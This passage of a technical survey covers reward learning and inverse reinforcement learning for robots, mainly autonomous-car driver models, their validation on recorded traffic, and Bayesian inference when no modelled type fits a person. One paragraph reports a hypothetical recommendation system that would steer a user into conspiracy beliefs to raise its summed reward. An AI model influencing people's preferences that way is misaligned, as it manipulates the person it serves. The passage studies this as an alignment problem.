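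The two groups differ mainly over which reward functions they allow. A designer who permits only weighted sums of braking and collision risk rules out the cancelling pair of lane rewards, which brings the problem closer to Hong and colleagues' experiments. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set may restore some guarantees, but only if the set contains the true reward function. A short list of features therefore protects against some errors in the choice rule but raises the risk of leaving out a feature that matters.

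Later work extends the analysis to people's comparisons between behaviours, the data that RLHF uses. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers the case where the algorithm has an imperfect model of the environment and must estimate hidden parts of the state. The resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the error in those estimates, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter.

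People can also be influenced to follow the rule more closely. Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people prefer the behaviour that collected more reward, while others assume that people prefer the one with better decisions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people the quantity that the algorithm assumed they were using, trained them to judge by it, or reworded the question. The first two brought people's answers close to either rule. Rewording helped only in some settings, and in a follow-up experiment, training people and then moving them to a new task produced no conformity to one of the rules, possibly because it tired them. This approach could work for the owner of a household robot, but not for the drivers an autonomous car meets on the road, because the car can't train them.

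### People whose preferences change

All of these results, like most robots that use a reward function for a person, treat that function as fixed. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) let it change in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. They give each person an internal model, which may contain preferences, a goal or beliefs about how a robot arm responds, and assume that the person acts noisily rationally given the model's current state. The internal model changes with what the person sees, and they fit the rule for this change to recordings of people who are still learning. Because every change in the internal model requires a new plan, the exact calculation is intractable, so they approximate the physics as linear and the rewards as quadratic. In a study with a real arm, the robot used the fitted rule to help people get better at controlling the arm.

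A robot can infer less from watching someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if the learner's average shortfall from the best choice vanishes over time, an observer can find the best action by copying the learner's latest one, but no method is guaranteed to recover the size of the rewards. If the learner is instead noisily rational, with estimates that converge on the truth, an observer who knows β can count how often the learner takes each action and work back to the rewards, much as the log-odds calculation did for the attentive driver. A robot needs the sizes of the rewards, not just the best action, to predict how often a novice driver will brake.

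A robot that serves a person faces a further difficulty, because its actions can change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob and a recommendation system that can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, and the first such recommendation scores −100. Once he has changed, he enjoys the material, and each further recommendation scores 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will influence him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. Judging every recommendation by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but would lock in the conspiracy theories if he already believed them when the system learned his preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's successive preferences should count. Each either led to influence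 that the person might not want or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing.

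## Testing the model against real behaviour before use

A designer who has a reward function for each type of driver can compare the functions' predictions with real driving before a robot relies on them. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, knew of no study that had done this for the driver models most often used in planners that predict people's reactions. Researchers had instead demonstrated these planners in simulation, either with simulated drivers, whose models were often just as untested, or with volunteers who steered a car seen from above on a screen. The volunteers were in no danger, felt no motion and did not see other cars grow larger as they approached. Siebinga and colleagues argue that the models should be checked against recorded traffic before any road test, because an unproven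 planner could hurt someone. Realistic driving simulators are expensive and still change how people drive.

### Three steps

Siebinga and colleagues prefer to test on recordings made without the drivers' knowledge, such as drone footage, because people may drive differently when they know that researchers are watching. The tester then extracts every instance of one kind of situation that the planner will face, such as a lane change. Choosing cases by hand, or keeping only cars above a certain speed, would remove the variety that makes the test worthwhile.

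Next, the tester checks which manoeuvre the model predicts. A small average distance between the predicted and real paths doesn't rule out a serious mistake, because a path that ends in a collision with a car in the next lane may lie very close to the path the driver took. Siebinga and colleagues therefore sort every prediction into one category, such as changing lane, following the car ahead, colliding or leaving the road. They call this the tactical level of driving.

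If the manoeuvre is plausible, the tester moves to the operational level and checks how the driver carries it out, using measures from research on human drivers. The time gap is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, and the time to collision is the same distance divided by the difference in speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 25, has a time gap of 1 second and a time to collision of 6 seconds. The tester can check the reward model in the driving example only at the tactical level, because the model predicts whether the driver brakes but not how hard or how late.

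### The test on German motorways

Siebinga and colleagues tried the procedure on the driver model from the 2018 paper by Sadigh and colleagues. They could rebuild the model because its code was public. Its reward function is a weighted sum of four features: the squared difference from a preferred speed, closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road edge and closeness to another car. The features have the same shape for every driver, and IRL estimates only the weights.

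The recordings came from highD, a set of drone videos of German motorways. The researchers used only lane changes to the left. The reward function could not have explained changes to the right, because it does not include the German rule that drivers must move back to the right when that lane is free. The researchers treated each of the remaining 5,581 lane changes as made by a different driver with their own weights.

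Fitting failed for 2,302 of them, or 41 per cent. In 97 per cent of the failures, the calculation moved strongly towards rewarding the driver for departing from their preferred speed, which can make the likelihood impossible to compute. The researchers had used each driver's highest recorded speed as the preferred one, and they suggest that this kind of feature may not suit real traffic.

They then put each of the 3,279 fitted models back in the scene it had learned from and gave it perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go, which no robot would have. Every human driver in the data had changed lane without a collision, but fewer than half of the models did.

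| What the fitted model did | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The models that changed lane left smaller margins than people did. Their average time gap as they crossed the line was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for the human drivers. Their average inverse time to collision, which rises as a crash gets nearer, was 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19. Both differences are statistically clear but small relative to the variation between drivers (0.23 and 0.30 standard deviations), so the collisions and road departures are stronger evidence against the model. The models that stayed in lane tended to tailgate, whereas real drivers stay close to a preferred gap.

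### How fitting made the reward function worse

Many of the collisions have the same cause. The collision feature is a zone of fixed size around each car, and the penalty depends only on the distance between the two vehicles, however fast they are approaching each other. A driver who moves left to overtake often safely enters the zone around a car in the left lane. IRL can't reshape the zone, so it can only explain the move by giving collisions a low weight. In the same scene, a model with that weight stays in its lane, because entering the zone is still penalised. It then hits the slower car ahead, because the penalty for a collision is small.

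The driving example shows how this can turn a modest mistake into a large one. Suppose the nudge is so gentle that attentive drivers see a collision risk of only 0.25, while the designer's feature gives it a risk of 1. With their true weight of 4, keeping speed scores −1 and braking scores −2, so they brake only 26.9 per cent of the time. IRL uses the feature's risk of 1 and returns a collision weight of 1, which makes attentive drivers look exactly like distracted ones. In a real merge with a risk of 1, the fitted model predicts that they brake 26.9 per cent of the time, but they actually brake 88.1 per cent of the time. If the designer had set the weight to 4 by hand, the prediction would have been wrong for the nudge but right for the merge.

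Siebinga and colleagues would expect a badly shaped collision feature to cause mistimed lane changes when the weights are picked by hand. Fitting the weights to real driving produced crashes as well. They advise changing the feature, for example by using time to collision instead of distance. Because the model is misspecified, more recordings would improve the weights only slightly.

A robot with such a model could be too aggressive or too cautious. If it wrongly predicts that a neighbouring driver will stay in lane, it may accelerate into the space the driver is about to enter. If it expects drivers to leave much smaller margins than they do, it will overestimate their aggressiveness and hold back too much.

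The test doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the reward function and how much from the way the researchers rebuilt the model. Their modelled driver looked only five video frames ahead, or a fifth of a second, in which a car at the average speed in the data covers about six metres. They took the number of steps from the earlier work, but the video's frame rate set the length of each step. A driver who joins a slow queue on the left to get past a lorry further ahead accepts a loss now for a later gain that such a short plan can't represent. Each model also learned from a single lane change. Because every recording contained a lane change, the test could not show how often the model would predict one when the driver stayed in lane.

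### Reward models that did better

Longer horizons and better features help. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) modelled a driver who looks five seconds ahead and makes a noisily rational choice among about 30 complete paths, each combining a target speed with a lane. The risk features depend on the time gaps in front and behind, and another feature measures how hard the manoeuvre would make other drivers brake. They fixed the collision weight at −10 instead of learning it with IRL, because the model then matched real driving more closely.

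The model was tested on 100 cars from a recording of a Californian highway. The error was the distance between a car's real position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable predictions. It averaged 2.07 metres with separate weights for each driver and 2.68 metres with one set of weights for everybody. A standard rule-based model of car-following and lane-changing had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 metres.

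These figures make the reward model look better than it is. The rule-based model had only one guess instead of three. The researchers also divided each car's 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 five-second segments, which must overlap, and used 35 chosen at random for fitting and the rest for testing. Most test segments therefore probably share several seconds with segments used for fitting. A robot that meets a stranger has no recording of that person's driving, so 2.68 metres is the fairer guide. The distance measure would also miss a predicted collision that ends close to the real position, the weakness Siebinga and colleagues warned about.

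Huang and colleagues also found that a closer fit can mean worse predictions. In one variant of their model, the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths whatever the modelled driver did. With one set of weights for all drivers, this variant lowered the error on the segments used for fitting from 2.23 to 2.16 metres but raised the error on test segments from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. The model had learned to avoid manoeuvres that looked dangerous only because the other cars did not make room.

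Researchers still use horizons of several seconds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) considers horizons from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for 47 people in a simulated highway task, where the score grows with the square of the driver's speed.

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used the German recordings to predict cut-ins, which are lane changes into a tight gap in front of another driver. Song modelled each encounter as a game between two noisily rational drivers and fitted the weights with IRL. The most accurate of the four models was right 76.4 per cent of the time. But drivers stayed in their lane in 78.5 per cent of cases, so a model that always predicted "stay" would have scored higher, though it would never have warned a robot of a cut-in.

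Song therefore also reports precision, the share of predicted cut-ins that really happened, and recall, the share of real cut-ins that the model predicted. The most accurate model had a precision of 51.0 per cent and a recall of 24.0 per cent, so it missed about three-quarters of the real cut-ins. Another model, which included features summarising the previous half second, had a precision of 42.0 per cent, a recall of 49.0 per cent and an accuracy of 72.1 per cent.

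Song's comparison with an older physics-based model is less convincing. The older model's reported precision of 4.4 per cent and recall of 39.0 per cent are impossible together if 21.5 per cent of the cases were cut-ins. At that recall, its precision would be 9.7 per cent even if it wrongly flagged every "stay". Song also reads the fitted weights as drivers' priorities, but three of the four quoted for the simplest model are exactly 2, the largest value the fitting procedure allowed.

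To catch more cut-ins, Song trained the models in a way that makes them overstate how likely a cut-in is. That suits a warning system, where a missed cut-in is worse than a false alarm. But a planner that weighs outcomes by their probability, like the robot in the driving example, needs probabilities that match how often people take each action.

### Situations missing from the recordings

A model can fit recorded traffic very closely even when the data don't determine its most important weight. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled drivers at four intersections in Washington, D.C., in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. Each simulated driver has ten parameters, anticipates what the others will do and sees them with a short delay. After fitting, the simulated vehicles were on average 1.00 metre from the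 positions of the 819 real ones.

The game model had an average error of 7.42 metres on 96 vehicles left out of the fitting, when given only the route. An IRL model's error was 8.03 metres, and that of SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, was 11.69 metres. Most of the game model's error was in timing, because it was no longer given the time each vehicle reached its end point and the recordings don't show when the traffic lights changed.

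The fit also did not distinguish between different accounts of how people drive. A version in which each driver assumed that the others would not react had an average error of 1.03 metres on the 819 vehicles, almost the same as the full model's. The difference appeared only when the researchers predicted the movements of vehicles left out of the fitting. Assuming that drivers anticipate each other's reactions then reduced the error by 0.47 metres for vehicles with another one nearby and by 0.07 metres for the rest.

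Khakpour and colleagues could not determine the weight on avoiding conflicts from the recordings of most drivers. The weight matters when two vehicles are about to come within roughly 3 metres of each other, but the typical predicted separation in the recordings was 9 to 13 metres. To see what the weight does, they shifted the timing of 12 pairs of recorded vehicles so that both vehicles in a pair would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. The simulated vehicles collided in 43 per cent of the 93 resulting conflicts.

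Raising the conflict weight tenfold reduced the collisions to 12 per cent, and adding a much stiffer penalty for near-contact removed them. The new weights did not worsen the predictions of recorded vehicles. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that designers should estimate the parameters that recordings can identify and set the others from targets for safety and comfort. This is a reasonable way to build a simulator whose drivers don't crash, but it does not show how real drivers behave in tight conflicts, because the researchers chose the weight to prevent collisions and had no recordings of such conflicts to check it against.

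### How accurate is accurate enough

No reward model will pass every check, so a designer has to decide which errors to tolerate. Siebinga and colleagues say that how much error is tolerable depends on the planner. A designer could find the limit by feeding the planner predictions that are wrong by a known amount and seeing how large the error can get before the robot behaves unsafely. They had no planner in their own test, so they could not say whether any of the errors they found were tolerable.

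Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* that a model must be accurate about the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether the interaction is safe, performs well and satisfies people. When a robot helps someone make tea, how quickly the person understands what the robot is doing matters, but a model of their arm movements would add nothing. When the robot hands over dishes, the arm movements matter a great deal.

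The same is true of the driving example. Suppose the robot merges only if it predicts at least a 0.7 probability that the driver will brake. It predicts 0.738 for a driver who braked for the nudge and 0.355 for one who ignored it. If attentive drivers actually brake 80 per cent of the time, not 88.1 per cent, the correct figures are 0.666 and 0.383. Because of the error, the robot merges ahead of the first driver when it should wait, but the robot waits for the second driver either way.

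Markkula and Dogar apply the idea to two traffic situations. For following another car, a simple model that keeps speeds and braking within normal human ranges may be enough to imitate a driver. To predict a driver, the model must also include the occasional late reaction or very hard braking, because a robot that expects only good driving will not be defensive enough. This may only require widening the probability distribution to cover rare extremes, without modelling where the driver is looking. The driver models that Khakpour and colleagues adjusted to avoid every collision would be a poor basis for such predictions.

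Merging requires much more. Markkula and Dogar think a model would at least need drivers who pursue consistent goals, signal their intentions and respond to other people's signals as local customs require. They present this list as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by removing one ability at a time from the model and seeing which removals change the outcome of the interaction. They could run these tests in simulation or have people interact with robots or virtual humans controlled by the model.

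Markkula and Dogar's argument also applies to black-box models. Such a model may reproduce all the important behaviour, but its average accuracy doesn't show whether it does, and the learning process doesn't reveal which behaviour is important. Markkula and Dogar report no experiment of their own, so they describe what a designer should look for but not how large an error is acceptable.

### Does resembling people make a model useful?

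Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether the models that behave most like people are also the most useful for training robots. They built eight models of motorway drivers from the highD recordings. Three used traffic rules, three were neural networks and two chose random accelerations. They also built six models of a person handing over an object from recordings of pairs of people. For each model, they trained a robot car or a robot receiver by trial and error against that model alone. They then tested each robot against every model of its task, refitted to separate recordings.

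The researchers compared the robots' average scores with several standard measures of how closely each model resembled the human data. For each measure, they took the model that scored as most human-like and calculated its regret, which is 0 if that model trained the best robot and 1 if it trained the worst. Regret varied widely with the measure and the task.

| Measure of resemblance to human data | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
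|---|---|---|
| Difference in distributions of speed, acceleration and so on, averaged | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference in distributions of acceleration only | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance between simplified trajectories | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Fréchet distance measures how much two sets of data differ in average and spread. In another version of the driving test, the researchers summarised the trajectories with a neural network before calculating this distance, and the regret ranged from 0.00 to 0.85 depending on the size of the network. No measure reliably picked good training partners in both tasks and under every setting.

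The averaged measure in the first row also ranked a neural network as the most human driver, though it crashed in 63 per cent of its drives. It ranked even the models with random accelerations above the three rule-based models, which almost never crashed. A model can match the overall distribution of speeds and distances while getting the sequence of events badly wrong.

Robots did not always do best when trained with the most realistic partner. Jiang and colleagues tested robots against drivers who followed one of the rule-based models, the Intelligent Driver Model. The robot trained with that model scored 26.9 on average, and robots trained with five of the other models did better. The researchers suspect that erratic drivers give a robot useful practice with difficult situations, as long as their behaviour retains some structure. Robots trained with the random drivers did poorly.

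Reward models were not among the fourteen, and the robots faced only fitted models, never people. The overall driving score also averages over eight kinds of simulated driver, five of which crashed in more than 40 per cent of the drives the researchers generated from them. A robot could therefore earn a high average by coping with simulated drivers that have few real counterparts. Training also differs from planning, in which the robot needs to forecast what the particular driver beside it will do. The study shows that a tester can't assume a model that resembles people more closely will be more useful, but it doesn't show that an inaccurate model is harmless in a planner.

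### What to measure

A test of the driving example should begin with the probability that the planner uses, which is the chance that a driver brakes when the robot moves over. The robot predicts 0.738 for drivers who braked for the first nudge. Checking this figure to within 0.07, about the size of the error that changed the robot's decision above, requires roughly 150 drivers who braked for a nudge and then faced a merge, and whose data weren't used to fit the weights. The test should also score the model separately on drivers who braked and drivers who didn't, since a model can do well overall by always predicting the more common response.

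Ordinary traffic recordings will contain few of these encounters, because they include no robot that nudges and few conflicts as tight as a merge. A test track or a realistic simulator can provide some of the missing encounters, although people may drive differently there. When the model predicts the right manoeuvre, the tester should compare its time gaps and times to collision with those of real drivers, both on average and in the worst cases.

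The remaining test is to run the planner with simulated drivers who differ from its model by the measured errors, and to count collisions and needless waits. For example, attentive drivers might brake 80 per cent of the time while the robot still assumes 88.1 per cent. Repeating this with larger errors shows how much inaccuracy the planner can tolerate, and repeating it with one feature removed at a time shows which parts of the reward function need the most accurate data. The test is more informative with several kinds of simulated driver, since a planner that copes only with the drivers in its own model may fail with others.

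## Inferring a person's type when no hypothesis is right

The robot will sooner or later meet a person whom none of its reward functions describes, however well the designer tests them. When someone fits neither type, the robot usually becomes confident in one of them rather than staying undecided. Bayes' rule only compares the types with each other, and their probabilities always add up to 1, so evidence against one type raises the probability of the other, even when both are wrong.

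### An assertive driver

Suppose the driver in the next lane is assertive, a type that the robot's model lacks. When a car drifts towards his lane from a distance, he eases off 88.1 per cent of the time, as often as an attentive driver would. When a car tries to merge in front of him, he brakes only 20 per cent of the time and otherwise holds his place. The robot starts with even odds and drifts towards his lane three times from a distance. The driver eases off all three times with probability 0.683.

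| Easings seen | Probability of "attentive" | Uncertainty (bits) | Predicted probability of braking for a merge | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.78 | 0.738 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.915 | 0.42 | 0.829 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.864 | 0.20 |

The robot's arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that people see a nudge and a merge as equally dangerous. Distant nudges can't test that assumption. The attentive reward function describes this driver exactly on distant nudges, so more of them would only make the robot more certain that the driver is attentive. As its certainty grows, the error in its forecast of the merge rises from 0.375 to 0.664, and it would have predicted the merge better if it had learned nothing about the driver.

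Other drivers fit neither type even when the robot only nudges. Suppose a driver brakes for 70 per cent of nudges, and the robot sees him brake 14 times out of 20. An attentive driver would brake about 18 times and a distracted one about 5 times. The robot now gives "attentive" a probability of 0.997 and puts the probability that he will brake for the next nudge at 0.88.

### Where the belief ends up

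Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, when every hypothesis is wrong, the belief ends up inside a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the starting belief and how the observations really arise. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and worked out how fast, including for models with infinitely many parameters.

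A robot with a short list of types needs only the simpler version in *The Bayesian Way* (2025). Let p\*(y) be the probability that the real person responds with y, and pₖ(y) the probability that type k would. The divergence of type k from the truth is

D(p\*‖pₖ) = Σ p\*(y) ln [p\*(y) / pₖ(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. If k̃ is the type with the smallest divergence, then

P(k̃ | y₁, …, yₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

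With two types, each observation adds ln [p₁(y)/p₂(y)] to the log-odds of type 1 against type 2. Over many observations, the average addition approaches D(p\*‖p₂) − D(p\*‖p₁). If type 1 is closer to the truth, this average is positive and the odds grow exponentially, even if type 1 is far from the truth. For the driver who brakes 70 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.116 for "attentive" and 0.402 for "distracted". The log-odds of "attentive" therefore rise by an average of 0.286 per nudge, which multiplies the odds by about 1.33.

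In the same calculation, the log-odds on "attentive" rise by 1.19 each time a driver brakes and fall by 1.81 each time he keeps speed. So with enough nudges, the robot will classify anyone who brakes more than 60.5 per cent of the time as attentive and anyone who brakes less often as distracted.

The result requires that every type start with some probability, that no type have an infinite divergence, and that one type be strictly closest. The first condition means that a type the designer left out can never gain any probability. Noisy rationality satisfies the second, because it gives every listed action some chance. The third fails for a driver who brakes exactly 60.5 per cent of the time. Berk gives an example in which the belief never converges, and this driver would be another. The evidence favours neither type on average, so the log-odds wander at random, and after 100 nudges the robot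 gives one of the types, determined by chance, a probability above 0.99 about three times in four.

Adding more types does not remove the problem. Suppose the robot can consider every possible collision weight, and half of its observations of the assertive driver are nudges and half are real merges. From the nudges alone it would infer a weight of 4, and from the merges alone 0.61. From both together, its belief settles on 2.16, with which it predicts that he brakes 54 per cent of the time in both situations. That prediction is badly wrong in each.

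These theorems have limits. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, but a driver's responses depend on the traffic and on what the robot has just done. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual conditions are not enough for the belief to concentrate, and offers only a preliminary extension to observations from changing distributions. For a robot, the theorems are best read as describing the direction in which its belief drifts.

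The robot can also become more certain of a hypothesis while its observations become harder to explain. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes an agent who believes that one of two signals appears with frequency q or 1 − q, but who in fact sees the same signal every time. The agent becomes certain that the frequency is q, although the signals seen so far become less and less probable under that hypothesis. A driver who brakes for every nudge would have the same effect on the robot. After 50 nudges the robot is practically certain that he is attentive, although an attentive driver would brake 50 times in a row with probability 0.0018. The robot still expects him to ignore about one nudge in eight.

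The book also discusses an example by the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, in which agents are slightly unsure about the frequencies themselves and give a tiny probability to every other frequency. If the long-run frequency matches neither hypothesis, the agent treats the record as uninformative and returns to its starting odds. A robot built this way would stay undecided about the driver who brakes for 70 per cent of nudges. It would still misjudge the assertive driver, because his response to distant nudges matches the attentive type's exactly.

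### Options the person did not have

A wrong list of the person's options distorts the robot's belief even if the reward functions are right, so Steinhardt and Evans's warning about actions the person could not have taken applies here too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive, brightly packaged peanuts and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

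In the driving example, suppose the lane on the far side of the driver is empty, and he can move into it at a penalty of 1 with no risk of a collision. An attentive driver will then change lane 70.5 per cent of the time, brake 26.0 per cent of the time, and keep his lane and speed 3.5 per cent of the time. If the robot records only whether he braked, it will record him as keeping speed in 74.0 per cent of nudges. The model predicts 73.1 per cent for a distracted driver, so an attentive driver looks distracted whenever he has room to move away.

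Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect a choice outside its list, because it has seen something it believed impossible. It should then fall back on safe behaviour. If the robot records the lane change as "keeping speed", it loses that warning. They analyse the harder cases, in which the person's choice is on the robot's list but the rest of the list is wrong. They sort these cases by how the robot's list differs from the real one, and by whether the best option across both lists was available to the person.

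They tested each class on four simulated maps of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and lava to avoid. A simulated person with a restricted set of possible routes demonstrated the best of them. From this one route, the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and how much they minded taking a long time. The true reward function was always among the robot's candidates, so only its list of routes was wrong. They ran 24 trials per class. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real list, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

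| Class | Error in the robot's list | Best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.059 |

The errors in the first two rows cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if the person would choose the same option from either list and both arrangements are equally likely. Swapping the robot's list with the person's then turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero. This does not help a designer who always errs in the same direction. Robots whose lists left out real options were overconfident, with beliefs whose entropy was 0.256 too low. Robots whose lists had too many options were underconfident by the same amount.

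In class B3, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot's list contained this route and shorter ones that touched less lava, but not the person's other route. The chosen route was therefore the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

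The large average for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret. The median regret was zero in every class, and the worst B3 trial, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the class's average. The lists were also random selections of routes, unlike real people's blind spots. In a fifth map, the researchers tried a more natural bias, a person who considers only routes that end at the goal because the word "goal" suggests an ending. That person's best available route was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed they had rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it had a regret of 0.666.

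Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. A generous list would have helped with the driver who changed lane, but not with the shopper, whose robot already assumed too many options. A robot car can't tell from the road alone which of these situations it faces.

### People who misjudge how things work

People may also know all their options but be wrong about what those options will do. Suppose an attentive driver thinks the robot car is only wandering and will probably swing back, so he puts the collision risk of a nudge at 0.5 instead of 1. Braking and keeping speed now both score −2, and he brakes half the time. That is below the dividing line of 60.5 per cent, so the robot will eventually become sure he is distracted. In a real merge, where he can see the danger, he would brake 88.1 per cent of the time,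 and the robot would hold back unnecessarily.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to learn such mistaken beliefs instead of treating the resulting actions as noise. They assume that a person is noisily rational but plans using imagined rules of motion, which may differ from the real ones. As in the experiments by Shah and colleagues on learning biases, the method needs some tasks in which the researchers already know what the person wants. It searches for the imagined rules that make the person's recorded actions in those tasks most probable. The researchers can then use these rules in place of the real ones to infer what the person wants in a new task.

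With only one known task, any behaviour could be explained by the person believing that every action leads straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this out. The researchers also tried restricting the outcomes the person might expect to ones that some available action could really produce. In simulations, more tasks made the estimates more accurate, and the restriction helped when the person's beliefs were close to reality.

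Reddy and colleagues then tested reward inference on a simulated person moving around a grid with badly mistaken beliefs about its rules. Standard maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people know the real rules, failed to learn what the person wanted. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it used the person's imagined rules, as learned by the new method. An algorithm that tried to learn the rewards and the imagined rules together did better than chance but much worse than the new method. They link this to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, since a person's behaviour depends on their beliefs about the world as well as their reward function.

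Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, which Hong and colleagues later used. Players had six actions and had to land at one of nine sites. Without help they crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The method fitted a model of the game's physics to their play, and the fitted game ran more slowly than the real one. In the assisted condition, a program worked out where each player's action would have taken the craft under the fitted physics, then chose the action that came closest to that result under the real physics. It did not need to know the player's landing site.

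With assistance, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They made 84 actions per minute instead of 18, and the craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Without help, they rated their understanding of how to complete the task at 6.42 but their intuitive understanding of the physics at 4.58, which fits the idea that they knew what they wanted but misjudged how to get it.

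The study is better evidence that the assistance works than that the inference does. Nobody can check the fitted physics against what the players believed, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the reason for slowing it. Only the simulations tested whether the method recovers people's wishes. The fitted physics had at most seven adjustable numbers. The method also assumes that a player's beliefs stay fixed, which suits an experienced operator better than a beginner. A robot car has a harder problem, because it meets each driver for a few seconds and has no earlier tasks in which it knew what that driver wanted.

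### Probing when the types are wrong

A robot that probes people, like the car in the 2016 study by Sadigh and colleagues, acts to make its belief more certain. When the assertive driver eases three times, the entropy of the robot's belief falls from 1 bit to 0.18, which the planner's reward for learning encourages. The planner calculates the value of each probe from how the listed types would respond to it, so it assigns no value to a probe that would expose an unlisted type.

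In the example, a closer nudge would quickly reveal the assertive driver. But both listed types respond the same way to close and distant nudges, so the planner expects to learn no more from a close nudge and has no reason to take the extra risk. Suppose the designer adds the assertive type and the robot starts with equal odds on all three. After three easings, it gives "attentive" and "assertive" 0.493 each, and predicts that the driver will brake for a merge with probability 0.537. That probability is still too high, but the robot now has a reason to find out more, and it can calculate that another distant nudge won't separate the two remaining types.

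When a robot probes, its choices also determine what evidence it gets. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents who repeatedly act, observe the result and update a belief within a model that may be wrong, and note that the agents' actions sometimes never settle down. Suppose the robot car, with only its original two types, meets the assertive driver every morning. It nudges from a distance when it thinks he is probably distracted and tries to merge when it thinks he is probably attentive. Each nudge raises the log-odds on "attentive" by 0.83 on average and each merge lowers them by 1.21, so the belief keeps swinging between the two types. In the long run the car tries to merge on about 41 per cent of mornings, and on four-fifths of those the driver doesn't brake.

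Recent work makes probing much more efficient, but it still depends on the list. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers people towards "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 dishes, and the robot doesn't know which. It receives the list of dishes and examples of how to make each one. It favours steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, which leaves the person to take the step that reveals the dish.

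In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The new method added 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 for a version of the 2016 probing method, 9.46 for the researchers' own earlier method, which ignored the history of the task, and 11.0 for a method that mainly updates its belief from what it sees. Ghose and colleagues say the 2016 method did poorly because it narrows its belief whether or not the remaining goal is right. In a run with a real robot, one of the researchers was making a kale and tomato smoothie, and the robot using the 2016 method fetched an onion. That method took seven extra steps, and the new method took one.

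If the robot favours the wrong dish on its list, it can still help with the steps that dish shares with the right one. The experiments tested only dishes on the list. Oatmeal with nuts, for example, is not one of the 30. In the robot's recipes that use oats, nuts appear only in parfaits, so the robot would treat a cook fetching oats and then nuts as strong evidence for a parfait, and it might bring yogurt. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people make no mistakes and never change their minds, which was true of the simulated cooks. They list the need for ready-made examples of each goal as a limitation, and suggest that language models could propose more goals and ways to pursue them.

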